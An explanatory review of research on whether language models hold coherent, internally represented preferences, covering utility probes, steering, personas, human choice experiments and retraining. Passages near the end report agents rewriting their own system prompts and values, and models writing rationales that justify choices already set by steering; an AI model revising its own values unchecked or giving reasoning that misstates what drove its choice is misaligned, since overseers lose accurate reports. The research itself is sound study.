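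People's preferences can have little effect on how well they do a task. A court interpreter may badly want the defendant to go free and still translate both sides equally well. Developers train language models to write well on request whatever the purpose, so the wording of a request may largely determine how much effort a model makes. A preference could then affect which answer the model gives without affecting how well it writes. The results on donation advice and supposedly random picks fit this explanation better than the idea that models have no preferences.

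A sharper experiment would not depend on how hard the model works. A researcher could give a model two finished essays, one clearly better, and let it choose which to enter for each of two causes. If the model regularly gave the better essay to the cause it ranks higher, its ranking would guide actions with consequences, even though it doesn't make the model work harder. If the model assigned the essays without regard to its ranking, there would be a much weaker case that its preference extends beyond the questionnaire.

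Whether the fitted ordering predicts behavior matters for the coherence argument. A model might have a preference cycle among outcomes that it ranks when asked but does nothing to bring about. If it traded around that cycle, it would lose nothing that it otherwise acts to keep, so it would have little reason to fix the cycle, however capable it was.

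## Evidence from inside the model

Two agents can make the same choices even if one stores a ranking and the other stores a separate answer for every pair. With a language model, researchers can look inside for the difference. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple linear predictor that estimates some quantity from these numbers. A probe for utility has the form

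û = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations for one option, w gives each activation a weight, and b is a constant.

To train a probe, a researcher fits utilities to the model's choices, gives the model one option at a time, and records its activations. The researcher then finds the weights that bring û closest to the fitted utilities, and tests them on options not used in training. The test is needed because a probe with enough weights can fit its training options even if the utilities are random. Google's Gemma-3-27B, for instance, has 5,376 activations per layer for each token (a word or part of a word), so a probe trained on 4,000 options could match almost any utilities.

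Mazeika and colleagues trained probes on models' activations to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's Thurstonian utility, then checked how well these predicted the model's choices. Accuracy was higher in deeper layers and in larger models, where it approached the accuracy of utilities fitted without the activations. They inferred that the models represent utilities internally and that coherent value systems are "emergent internal representations".

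### What a successful probe leaves open

Like a utility function, a probe that gives each option one number can't represent a cycle of preferences. If a language model chose among the three cars as the car-chooser does, a probe could reproduce its fitted scores exactly and still get the usual choice between A and C wrong, because the analyst removed the cycle by fitting the scores before examining the model's activations.

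Mazeika and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing the probe's predictions with actual choices. But a probe that gives each option a single score can predict choices more accurately when those choices are closer to a single ordering. Some of the improvement in larger models' probes may therefore reflect only the more consistent choices that also improve the utility function's fit.

Training a linear probe on comparisons doesn't help. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, points out that scoring the difference between two sets of activations is the same as scoring each set and subtracting:

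w · (h(A) − h(B)) = w · h(A) − w · h(B)

Kirin tested whether activations represent preference as a property of each option or as a relation between two, like winning at rock-paper-scissors. Two small nonlinear networks used the activations of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small language model, to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. The network that took in both replies together was right 65.6% of the time, and the one that scored them separately was right 64.9% of the time, a difference too uncertain to settle the question. An earlier version of the work reported 95.2% accuracy and evidence for the relational view, but Kirin withdrew both after finding several errors, including that the test always put the preferred reply first. The study used people's preferences, but the same comparison applied to a model's own choices could reveal cycles that a linear probe cannot detect.

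A linear probe could also return a cycle if the researcher recorded the model's activations for each option while showing it beside a rival. The activations for car A might differ depending on whether it appears beside B or C, which would change its score. Mazeika and colleagues showed the models each outcome on its own, which leaves out any conflict that arises only when a model compares options.

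A probe can find a ranking in an agent that doesn't store one. Consider the agent that chooses between ten options by looking up each pair in a table of 45 answers, and suppose its activations for an option are that option's nine answers, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the answers are consistent, a probe that adds up each option's answers recovers the ranking, giving 9 to the top option, 8 to the next and so on. If someone then reverses the answer for the third and seventh options, the choices contain a cycle, but the same probe still predicts 42 of the 45 correctly. Of the other three, it gives both options the same score in two and gets one wrong.

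Nothing in that agent uses the total. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can decode a feature the model does not rely on. Researchers commonly run two checks. They can train the same kind of probe on random labels to see how accurate it can become by memorizing words, or they can remove the probe's direction from the activations, as Elazar and colleagues did, and see whether the model's behavior changes.

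### A preference vector in two models

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's larger Qwen-3.5-122B. Each model chose which of two tasks to complete, drawn from a pool of 6,000 that included everyday chatbot requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The researchers fitted utilities to these choices, then trained a probe on 4,000 of the tasks to predict the utilities from the model's activations at the end of the user's message. They call the probe's weights the preference vector.

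The question was whether the vector is evaluative, meaning that it represents how favorable something is to the model in its current context. Whether ice cream is good, unlike whether it is cold, depends on who is eating it. If the vector is evaluative, it should predict the model's preferences, change when the model's evaluation changes, and affect the model's choices.

| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
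|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities of new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Correlation when the probe had no training on the task's topic | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Rise in the chance of choosing a task, from steering against it to steering toward it | 94 points | 6 points |

The probes predicted utilities better than a probe trained on a separate text-embedding model, which represents what a task is about but did not make the choices. The difference was larger for topics left out of training.

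The probe's scores also changed with the model's preferences. When Gilg and colleagues added a line such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt, changes in the probe's scores for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. In a harder test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography from liking a subject to disliking it. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

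They then paired harmful requests with harmless rewrites and had Gemma process a reply that carried out each one. By default, the probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 lower on average. With a prompt describing a cruel character, it scored them 1.15 higher. For the text-embedding probe, the difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative. The reversal is good evidence that the vector tracks more than content, but it appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the request in Gemma, and at both points in Qwen, the difference shrank toward zero but did not reverse.

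Some prompts gave the model competing tastes. For example, a prompt might state that the model loves math and finds cheese tedious, then present a math problem about cheese. The probe's scores again followed the model's choices, with a correlation of 0.88. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the probe reads out "the model's own resolution of the conflict", since the prompt doesn't specify how to weigh the two tastes.

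The model combines two considerations into one choice, as the car-chooser does whenever it picks a car. This settles each choice but doesn't necessarily make the preferences consistent. For a consistent ranking, the model must weigh the two considerations the same way in every comparison, and the correlation doesn't show whether it does. A single score also can't show the two considerations separately.

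### Steering the choice

To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, a technique called steering. Across 150 pairs of tasks, the chance that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% when they steered against it to about 99% when they steered toward it. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. They chose the maximum strength after seeing the results, but this is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

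Gemma may not normally depend on this vector, though. When the researchers removed it from the activations, Gemma made the same choice in 98 to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices, with only 75 to 96% staying the same. The researchers suggest that Gemma can choose without the vector because many other directions carry the information. They also say that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter, but removing a random direction was just as small a change and had a larger effect.

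Steering hardly worked in Qwen, although its probe was more accurate. The trial covered only ten pairs, and Qwen may need a different technique because it routes text through different parts of its network. Even so, the result shows why the probes of Mazeika and colleagues alone can't establish that models use an internal utility to choose.

Even the strong effect in Gemma is compatible with cyclic preferences. An experimenter could steer Gemma toward A when the alternative is B, toward B when it is C, and toward C when it is A. If each intervention worked 99% of the time, Gemma's three choices would form a cycle in about 97% of rounds. This is possible because the vector affects how favorable a task is in the current prompt, and those values need not agree from one prompt to the next.

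Gilg and colleagues also looked for the point at which Gemma settles on an answer. They recorded its activations at the marker that ends the user's message and copied them into a prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. In one set of trials, this reversed about 84% of choices. When they replaced both tasks in the second prompt with unrelated ones, copying the activations still reversed 31% of choices. So part of what Gemma stores at that point is a position, such as "the second option", rather than a preference for a task.

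### One vector, several rankings

Language models can adopt personas with different preferences. Gilg and colleagues compared Gemma's default assistant with six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a cruel character. They trained a probe to predict utilities from the assistant's activations alone, then applied it to the other personas' activations. For all six, the probe predicted the persona's utilities better than the assistant's utilities did. The cruel character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's utilities, but +0.24 with the probe's predictions. Steering with the assistant's vector also worked on all six, moving the average chance of choosing a task from about 5% to 95%.

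The personas seem to share some, but not all, of the mechanisms behind their preferences. The researchers trained probes on one of the six non-default personas and applied them to the activations of another. On average, the probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with the utilities of the persona whose activations they used, and 0.67 with those of the persona they were trained on.

Sharing may also depend on whether a persona comes from training or from a prompt. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, rather than only prompting it to act as one. The assistant's probe then correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at +0.05 with the assistant's. Probes transferred better to characters trained into Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

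These results are relevant to whether a model's choices follow a mixture of preference rankings. In Gemma, one vector encodes a different ranking for each persona, and some of the rankings conflict. Finding a single preference vector therefore does not show that a model has a single set of preferences.

### What a repair would look like

Evidence that a model resolves its own inconsistent preferences would have to include two conflicting signals inside the model before it reflects, a traceable change in one or both afterward, and choices that follow the change.

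Suppose a model chooses C over A because C looks better, although its other choices put A ahead of C. A researcher would first look for one signal in the activations that favors A and another that favors C, and use steering to show that both affect the choice. Finding that the model represents C as better looking wouldn't be enough, because a model that had stopped caring about looks could still represent C that way.

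The model would then consider its three choices together. Afterward, the researcher would apply the same probes as before, since new ones might fit better even if the model had not changed. If the signals had changed and the model now chose A, the researcher could restore the earlier activations and see whether it went back to C. A comparison group could reflect on something unrelated for the same amount of time.

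Such measurements could separate cases that look identical from outside. In each of these, the model now chooses A over C:

| What happened | What the researcher would find |
|---|---|
| The model stopped caring about looks | Steering the signal for looks no longer affects the choice |
| It reached a compromise | Both signals still matter, with the same weights in every comparison |
| It formed a habit about this one pair | Both signals are as before, but something specific to the pair overrides them |
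| It copied its earlier reasoning | The change disappears when that text is no longer in the conversation |

When an agent compromises between conflicting preferences, both signals could remain as strong as before even as their contributions to the choice change, so probes alone could miss the change.

### Partial evidence

No published study appears to have shown such a repair in a language model, but several have shown parts of the pattern.

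In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained one probe on examples about moral rules and another on examples about consequences, then picked out scenarios in which the two made confident, opposite predictions. Models gave more varied answers to those scenarios, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.36 in three models. We would expect this variation if a model had an unresolved conflict, but hard scenarios might cause both the variation and the probes' disagreement, and Xu and colleagues did not control for difficulty. The probes' predictions also often changed when the wording changed, and steering along the probes' directions affected whether a model picked option A or B but did not improve its ethical accuracy. The probes may therefore have detected features of the test questions instead of competing moral considerations.

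Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, studied trade-offs between ten values, such as honesty, privacy and helpfulness. They gave each value a position on a shared scale in the activations, and used the difference between two positions to predict which value a response would favor. Like a utility probe, this method can't represent a cycle at any one moment, because the margins must add up:

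margin(A, B) + margin(B, C) = margin(A, C)

But Che and Wu tested the scale on pairs of values they had left out when building it, so the test could have shown the scale to be wrong. Across five models, it ranked responses moderately well, scoring 0.69 to 0.81 on a measure where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. It worked best for conflicts involving helpfulness or people's autonomy. When they built the scale from fewer pairs, it put honesty and privacy in the wrong order in some models. The values may not share one scale, or the method may just have had too little data, since only one of those pairs involved privacy. In one model, steering along the predicted directions shifted trade-offs the intended way for all eight pairs they tried. Che and Wu say that identifying the model's own mechanism would take further causal tests.

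Internal signals can change while a model reasons. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tracked a probe for argument validity as models checked solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning. The probe's estimate that the reasoning was valid moved in the wrong direction, from near 50% at the start to above 80% just before the verdict. The probe also measured logical validity, not preferences. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) compares activations from before and after a model's written reasoning to detect when a hint has influenced its answer. The same design would suit a test of whether a model repairs a preference cycle while reasoning about it.

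A model's written account of resolving a conflict between preferences would not be enough to show how it did so, because the model could describe a careful compromise after something else had already settled the choice. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict from a model's activations whether it would use a software tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering those activations reversed between 7 and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar effect for a direction that represents both what is good and what is true. Changing that direction led models to write a rationale to match, even when this made them less factually accurate.

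If models repair their preferences during training, researchers would have to compare saved copies from before and after. This could be difficult. In the experiment with the sadistic version of Qwen, the old probe failed on the retrained model, but a new one correlated at 0.71 with its utilities. When an old probe stops detecting a preference, the model may have lost it or may have started to represent it differently.

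## What agents do when they revise inconsistent choices

One way to check whether an agent has revised its preferences is to compare them before and after a decision. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked people to rate a set of items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually went up and the rejected one's went down. Psychologists made such comparisons for about fifty years before two researchers pointed out that their standard measure could rise even when no preference had changed.

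Psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes clash with their behavior. Someone who picks one poster while still liking the other can ease the discomfort by coming to like the first more and the second less. If that is what happened, Brehm had found a kind of preference repair, in which people change their attitudes to fit a choice that didn't quite match them.

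In 2010, Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that these free-choice experiments could not show that choosing changes a person's attitudes. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice reveals something about those attitudes that the first rating missed. The second rating will therefore tend to agree with the choice even if the attitudes don't change.

### How ratings can spread when attitudes stay fixed

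Suppose a person likes one poster 6 out of 10 and another 4 out of 10, and this never changes. Each rating they give is equally likely to be one point too low, exactly right or one point too high. One time in nine, both posters get a 5, and a researcher picks them as an evenly matched pair.

The person then chooses the better poster 80% of the time. In the second rating, new errors replace the old ones, so the better poster averages 6 and the other averages 4. If the person chose the better poster, the chosen one has gained a point on average and the rejected one has lost a point, which makes a spread of 2. If the person chose the other poster, the spread is −2. The average is

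0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2

A researcher who expects zero from a person with fixed attitudes will wrongly conclude that choosing changed them.

The sum doesn't depend on when the choice happens. If the person rated the posters twice and chose afterward, the average spread would still be 1.2, although a choice can't affect a rating that came before it. Chen and Risen used this order as their control condition. People ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first placed 7th and 9th. Half of them made this choice between the two rankings and half made it after both. The spread is the number of places the chosen print rose plus the number the rejected print fell:

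| Experiment | Choice between the rankings | Choice after both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| First, 80 people | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second, 100 people | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In the first experiment, the difference between the groups was well within what chance could produce. Chen and Risen also analyzed these data in the traditional way, dropping people from the first group if they chose their 9th-ranked print but keeping everyone in the second group. Choosing then appeared to have a statistically significant effect. In the second experiment, people made one choice before reranking the prints and knew they would receive the print they chose, which should cause more dissonance. The gap was larger but narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

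Chen and Risen found the same flaw in a study of four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. The children first chose between two stickers, A and B, that they seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker, B, and a third, C, that they seemed to like just as much. They picked B only 37% of the time, and the original researchers inferred that rejecting it had made the children like it less. But three of the six possible rankings put A above B: A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. Only the first puts B above C, so children with fixed preferences should pick B about a third of the time.

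### What remains after the correction

Chen and Risen also offered a general proof that spreading follows from fixed preferences and noisy ratings. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the proof is incorrect as stated, although a narrower version holds. This weakens the claim that every free-choice experiment must produce the artifact, but the control groups show that the artifact occurs in practice.

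Another way to remove the artifact is to make the choice uninformative. In the poster example, choosing by coin toss would bring the average spread due to the artifact to zero, so any remaining spread would need another cause. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) describes an experiment in which people thought they were choosing between vacation destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen actually showed nonsense strings. People still gave higher ratings afterward to the destinations they believed they had picked, but not to those a computer picked for them.

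Izuma and Murayama combined four studies with suitable controls and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of uncorrected studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) later combined 43 studies, covering 2,191 people, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* and put the corrected effect at 0.40. Choosing seems to change how people rate things, by perhaps two-thirds as much as psychologists once thought.

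The effect may not extend to later choices with money at stake. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) paid people according to their choices between gambles. In the first stage, each target gamble was randomly paired with an obviously better or obviously worse alternative, and this determined whether people chose it. People then compared the same target gambles with new ones that were neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Those who had earlier chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times out of 8 on average, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them. But people have little to regret after an obvious choice, so this experiment didn't test whether they adjust their preferences after a hard one.

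### A cycle can vanish by chance

A researcher who studies preference cycles could repeat the free-choice mistake. The agent described earlier has no cycle in its tendencies, but its three choices still form one by chance in 24% of rounds. Suppose the researcher tests many such agents for one round, keeps only those that produce a cycle, asks them to reflect, and tests them again. Even if reflection does nothing, 76% of them will now be consistent. The researcher might report that three-quarters of the agents repaired their preferences, although their tendencies never contained a cycle.

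The same thing can happen with an agent whose tendencies do form a cycle. The car-chooser makes consistent choices in 60% of rounds, so a researcher who asks it to reflect after a cyclic round will probably see the cycle disappear in the next one, even if the agent hasn't changed.

### Showing people their own inconsistencies

In some experiments, unlike free-choice experiments, researchers tell people that their choices are inconsistent and then let them decide what to change. The statistician Leonard Savage went through a similar process on his own. After choosing inconsistently between gambles like those in the Allais paradox, he reversed one of his choices and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error".

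*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) describes two early attempts to find out whether other people would do the same. In 1968, MacCrimmon gave people decisions that tend to produce violations of the axioms, discussed the violations with them in person, and let them change their answers. People may have changed an answer because they agreed with the interviewer, or because an expert had just told them what was wrong with it.

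In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave people written arguments for and against their earlier choices. The arguments concerned the sure-thing principle, which holds that an outcome two options share shouldn't affect the choice between them. Few people revised their choices. Humphrey and Kruse (2024) studied the same question with 147 people and real payments in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, and again found that violations persisted after people read the case for the principle.

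These results count against the idea that an agent will drop an inconsistency once somebody explains it. They don't show whether the people who kept their choices understood the principle and rejected it, or didn't understand it. To find out, a researcher needs to know which principles people accept before they see their own violations.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment had three stages. First, 110 people, mostly students, decided which rules they wanted to make choices on their behalf. For instance, if someone chose gamble A over B and B over C, the transitivity rule would automatically choose A over C for them. Anyone who didn't select the rule would make that last choice themselves. People then made 33 choices between gambles, many of which earlier researchers had used to get people to violate such rules. Finally, whenever someone's choices broke a rule they had selected, the screen showed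 the rule and the choices side by side. The person could change any of the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Each of these decisions could affect the person's payment.

In the first stage, 83% of people selected transitivity as a rule they wanted to follow, and 43% of them went on to violate it at least once. Wanting to follow a rule didn't make people better at following it. Across all the rules, people who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't selected it, a difference that chance could explain.

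The experiment also included a reversed version of each rule. Reversed transitivity would take someone who had chosen A over B and B over C, and choose C over A. Only 11% of people selected it. Here is what people did when their choices broke a rule they had selected:

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left both as they were | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
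| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Reversed transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| All six reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

The "other" cases are those in which people changed some choices but also dropped the rule, or changed choices that still broke it.

When people's choices broke transitivity, they usually kept the principle and changed a choice. In free-choice experiments, people instead come to like what they chose more and what they rejected less. Whether people revise their choices or their attitudes therefore depends partly on what the experiment shows them. People have a reason to treat a choice as the error if they have just endorsed a rule that it breaks, but people who have just picked a poster have only that choice to go by.

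People left about a third of all violations unchanged, even though they knew about them and had said they wanted to follow the rule. Fatigue may be one reason. People left their first violation of a given rule unchanged 31% of the time and their last one 40% of the time, although this difference could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, the share of violations left unchanged rose from 33% to 65%. This fits Grace's condition that a conflict must matter enough to be worth an agent's effort.

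### What pressure from the experimenter could explain

People may revise a choice because they think the experimenter wants them to. The reversed rules help measure this effect because the same experimenter presented them in the same neutral wording. If people were only following whatever rule they were shown, they would have changed their choices to fit the reversed rules as often as the standard ones. People who had selected both a rule and its reverse changed their choices to fit the standard rule in 40% of the cases where they had violated it, compared with 19% for the reversed rule. On this comparison, a general willingness to follow any rule shown could account for about half of the revisions.

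The reversed rules can't measure the pressure to look sensible, because a person who feels it will follow a sensible rule and drop a silly one without necessarily caring about either.

People may also change their choices out of restlessness. Reversing any one of the three choices in a cycle breaks it, so even a random change will look like a repair. Nielsen and Rehbeck didn't ask people to reconsider choices that already fitted the standard rules, because they expected the extra screens to tire people out. But choices that broke reversed transitivity contained no cycle, so they can serve as a rough substitute for that missing comparison. People changed at least one choice in 27% of those cases, compared with 78% of the cases that broke ordinary transitivity. This suggests that inconsistency prompted many of the changes, although the 22 reversed cases came from only about a dozen people.

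The evidence is much weaker for independence, the condition that people's choices in the Allais paradox violate. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated this part of the experiment online with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of violations, and to fit the reversed rule in 31% as well. Online participants paid less attention and understood less, so some may have followed either rule without thinking about it.

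The online experiment also included puzzles with tempting wrong answers, a standard test of how carefully people reflect. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 36% of cases and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%. Nielsen and Rehbeck call this analysis suggestive, and it covers only one axiom in a noisy sample. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that more capable agents will bring their choices into line with the axioms, because the higher scorers were no more likely to change their choices than to drop the axiom.

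Nielsen and Rehbeck did not design the experiment to study which choices people gave up, and their main results count all the changes together. The presentation may also have influenced which choices people gave up. If someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, applying the rule to the first two choices gives A over C, which can make C over A look like the mistake. Starting from B over C and C over A would instead make A over B look like the mistake. One participant reported that the choices that broke the rule had been the most troubling to make, and described switching all of those choices back to what the rule would pick.

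### AI systems that rewrite their own instructions

Most language models can't change their own parameters, but researchers can let them edit their system prompt, the standing instructions they read before each task. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, did this with six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4o. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new version, tried it out in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopted the draft or declared that no further changes were needed. In a third of the 54 runs, the model had no assigned goal. In another third it had to make itself happier, and in the rest it had to make itself better, in whatever sense it chose.

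Both Claude models declared themselves finished in every run. GPT-4o did so in only one of nine runs, and Stroganov extended another of its runs to 101 versions. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and remained through many rounds of editing.

Stroganov did not measure whether any model removed a conflict between its preferences. The analysis tracked values through words in the prompts, so if words related to honesty appeared in one version and not in the next, that counted as a removal. But a model can drop the word and remain just as honest. It can also keep "honest" and "kind" in every version without deciding what to do when the truth would hurt someone, so the conflict can remain even when the prompt looks stable. Declaring the work finished doesn't show that the model resolved anything either, since a model that never looked for conflicts could stop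 after the first draft.

One of Stroganov's checks comes closer to a useful before-and-after comparison. A model answered the same test question under an old prompt and its replacement, then judged which answer was better without knowing which prompt had produced each. The judgment counted only if it stayed the same when the answers appeared in the opposite order. This tests whether a revision improved the answers by the model's own standards. A researcher could use the same two prompts with questions about pairs of options to see whether a revision removed a cycle.

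Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) looked at behavior directly in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5, repeatedly improved a program for one of six tasks, such as packing circles into a square. Each agent's instructions contained a short statement of values. One version favored openness, for instance through a preference for bold changes over safe ones, and another favored conservation.

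When the statements stayed fixed, a run with openness values outscored a run with conservation values in roughly four out of five pairings across the tasks. An agent that edits such a statement may therefore change what it does as well as how it describes itself.

In a separate condition, Liang and colleagues let the agents revise their own values. The differences in performance narrowed, as the agents with the best-performing values got worse and those with the worst-performing values improved. The agents may have settled on the same coherent set of values, but their revised statements could also have drifted toward the model's usual habits or become too vague to matter. Some of the narrowing could also be due to chance, because the best and worst scores in one set of runs tend to be less extreme in the next.

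This experiment didn't measure whether agents remove preference conflicts either. Each agent began with one kind of value, so its statement contained no deliberate conflict, and the outcome was a score on a coding task. The experiment would be more relevant if the researchers put the openness and conservation statements in the same file, let the agent edit it, and recorded which statement the agent weakened. They could then offer the agent new choices between bold and safe changes to see whether it acted on the edit.

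Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning usually made models' choices more orderly as outcomes improved. But they did not show the models their earlier choices and ask them to settle the contradictions, so the finding does not establish how the models would resolve them.

### A before-and-after test

A researcher can combine the useful parts of these experiments into a test for language models. The researcher first checks that the agent has a conflict by asking about every pair many times, in separate conversations and in both orders, and looking for cycles in the agent's usual choices. A search through many sets of three options will turn up some cycles by chance, so the researcher then asks a new batch of questions and keeps only the cycles that reappear. Detecting weak preferences takes many questions. If the car-chooser picks C over A in 120 of 200 answers, random choice would produce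 at least 120 picks of C only about 0.3% of the time, but 12 out of 20 would be weak evidence of a preference.

The next step is reflection. A researcher can start any number of identical copies of a language model, which is impossible with people, and assign them at random to different conditions:

| What the copies see | What the condition measures |
|---|---|
| Their three conflicting choices, with the conflict pointed out | Whether they change anything once they know about it |
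| The same three choices, without comment | Whether they notice the conflict unaided |
| Three choices that don't conflict | How often they change their minds whenever they look back |
| Three choices that don't conflict, with a suggestion that they should form a cycle | How readily they go along with any criticism |
| An unrelated task of the same length | How much their choices shift without reflection |

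In the first condition, the researcher should point out that the three choices conflict but not recommend a solution, and should vary which choice comes last. The copies must be free to leave the conflict unresolved. The second condition matters most for Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast, because they expect capable AIs to notice their own conflicts without help.

Each copy then writes a short note of instructions for its future choices, and the researcher adds the note to new conversations. Without this kind of memory, a model that answers each question separately would carry nothing forward. The agent in this test is therefore the model together with its note. Koch (2026) argues in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* that any claim of self-modification must specify what the system includes, because a model hasn't modified itself when an outside trainer changes it.

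The researcher should then give every copy new comparisons, including the original three pairs in new wording and pairs that did not come up in the reflection. With ten options, each pair belongs to eight sets of three, so reversing one choice may remove one cycle and create others. The researcher should also offer close substitutes, such as car D in place of C, to check whether a copy has changed more than its answer to one question.

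Koch distinguishes between changes to an output, a rule, the mechanism that controls rules, and the criterion for judging revisions. In the car example, an agent might choose A over C once, always choose A over C from then on, or start weighing speed, safety and beauty the same way in every comparison. It might also decide that cycles don't matter. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did something similar when they dropped a rule and kept their choices. The fresh comparisons can help distinguish these cases, but a fixed set of weights and a long list of special cases could produce the same answers.

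The researcher compares all the copies in each condition, including those that refused to change anything. Comparing only the copies that revised their choices would repeat the mistake of dropping people who chose their 9th-ranked print. Suppose copies shown the conflict go from choosing C over A 60% of the time to 35%, while copies given the unrelated task go from 60% to 58%. Reflecting on the conflict then accounts for 23 points of the 25-point drop.

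Finally, a study should record which preference the agent gave up. The car-chooser can break its cycle by reversing any one of its three choices, but an ordering fitted to equal numbers of earlier choices from each pair predicts only that it will give up its preference for C over A.

With enough cycles, the researcher can count how often a copy gives up the choice that the fitted ordering contradicts. Among repairs that reverse exactly one choice, a random guess would be right a third of the time. In 100 unrelated cycles, guessing would get 43 or more right less than 5% of the time. A count near 33 would mean that the fitted ordering summarizes the agent's past choices but predicts its repairs no better than chance, while a count near 100 would make the ordering a good guide to both. The researcher could score other predictions the same way, such as that the agent will give up the choice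 it found hardest to make.

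## When the fitted ordering is used to retrain the agent

Training an agent on a fitted ordering can change the agent. Suppose a developer records 100 of the car-chooser's choices from each pair, fits the ranking A, B, C, and trains the agent to follow it. If the training works, the agent now usually chooses A over C, and its cycle is gone. This counts as a preference repair because something inside the agent changed, but the developer's method determined which choice was reversed.

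If the developer had asked about C and A ten times as often, the Bradley–Terry ranking would have been C, B, A. Training on it would reverse two of the agent's usual choices instead of one. With retraining, the number of times each question is asked affects what the agent does as well as the analyst's summary. Whichever ranking the developer trained on would fit the retrained agent very well.

### Training on a cleaned-up ranking

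Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, introduced a method of this kind called REPAIR. It gives each item a win–loss rate:

(wins − losses) / comparisons

It then ranks the items by this rate, writes out the comparisons the ranking implies, and trains a language model on them. For the car-chooser, the rates are 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C. With ten times as many questions about C and A, the rates become −0.13, 0 and 0.13, so this method reverses the ranking too.

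The rule can also lose preferences that no other preference contradicts. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats D, then B and C have one win and one loss each, so the rule ranks them equal even though B beat C. Liu and colleagues also tried Bradley–Terry scores and the Elo ratings used in chess, which gave slightly better results.

Their main experiment used people's comparisons of summaries of the same text. These were quite consistent, with no cycle in 98.4% of sampled sets of five summaries. The researchers therefore flipped 10% of the labels at random, which lowered the figure to 87.6%. REPAIR used the 14,800 labels, both flipped and unflipped, to produce 30,900 comparisons without any cycles.

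The researchers trained copies of Llama 3 8B on different versions of the data and tested them on 200 other texts:

| Extra training | Agreement with people | Sets of five without a cycle | Same choice in both orders | Opposite choice when asked which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Labels with 10% flipped | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| REPAIR's comparisons | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
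| REPAIR's comparisons and their opposites | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Training on the inconsistent labels raised the share of sets without a cycle by 10.8 points, and cleaning up the labels added another 3.5. A developer can therefore make a model much more consistent without fitting a ranking.

REPAIR barely changed agreement with people, but it also doubled the amount of training data. When Liu and colleagues used equal amounts of data, REPAIR still raised the share of sets without a cycle, from 92.4% to 96.3%, but agreement with people fell from 71.3% to 69.1%. They attribute the fall to information lost when they shrank the larger dataset to match the smaller one. The fall may also be due to chance, because the test was small.

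As the last column shows, the model still contradicted itself 39% of the time when asked which summary was worse, even after training on a consistent ranking. An agent with a stored ranking could use it to answer both which summary was better and which was worse. This model had learned to say which was better more consistently, but it was consistent about which was worse only after the researchers trained it on that question too.

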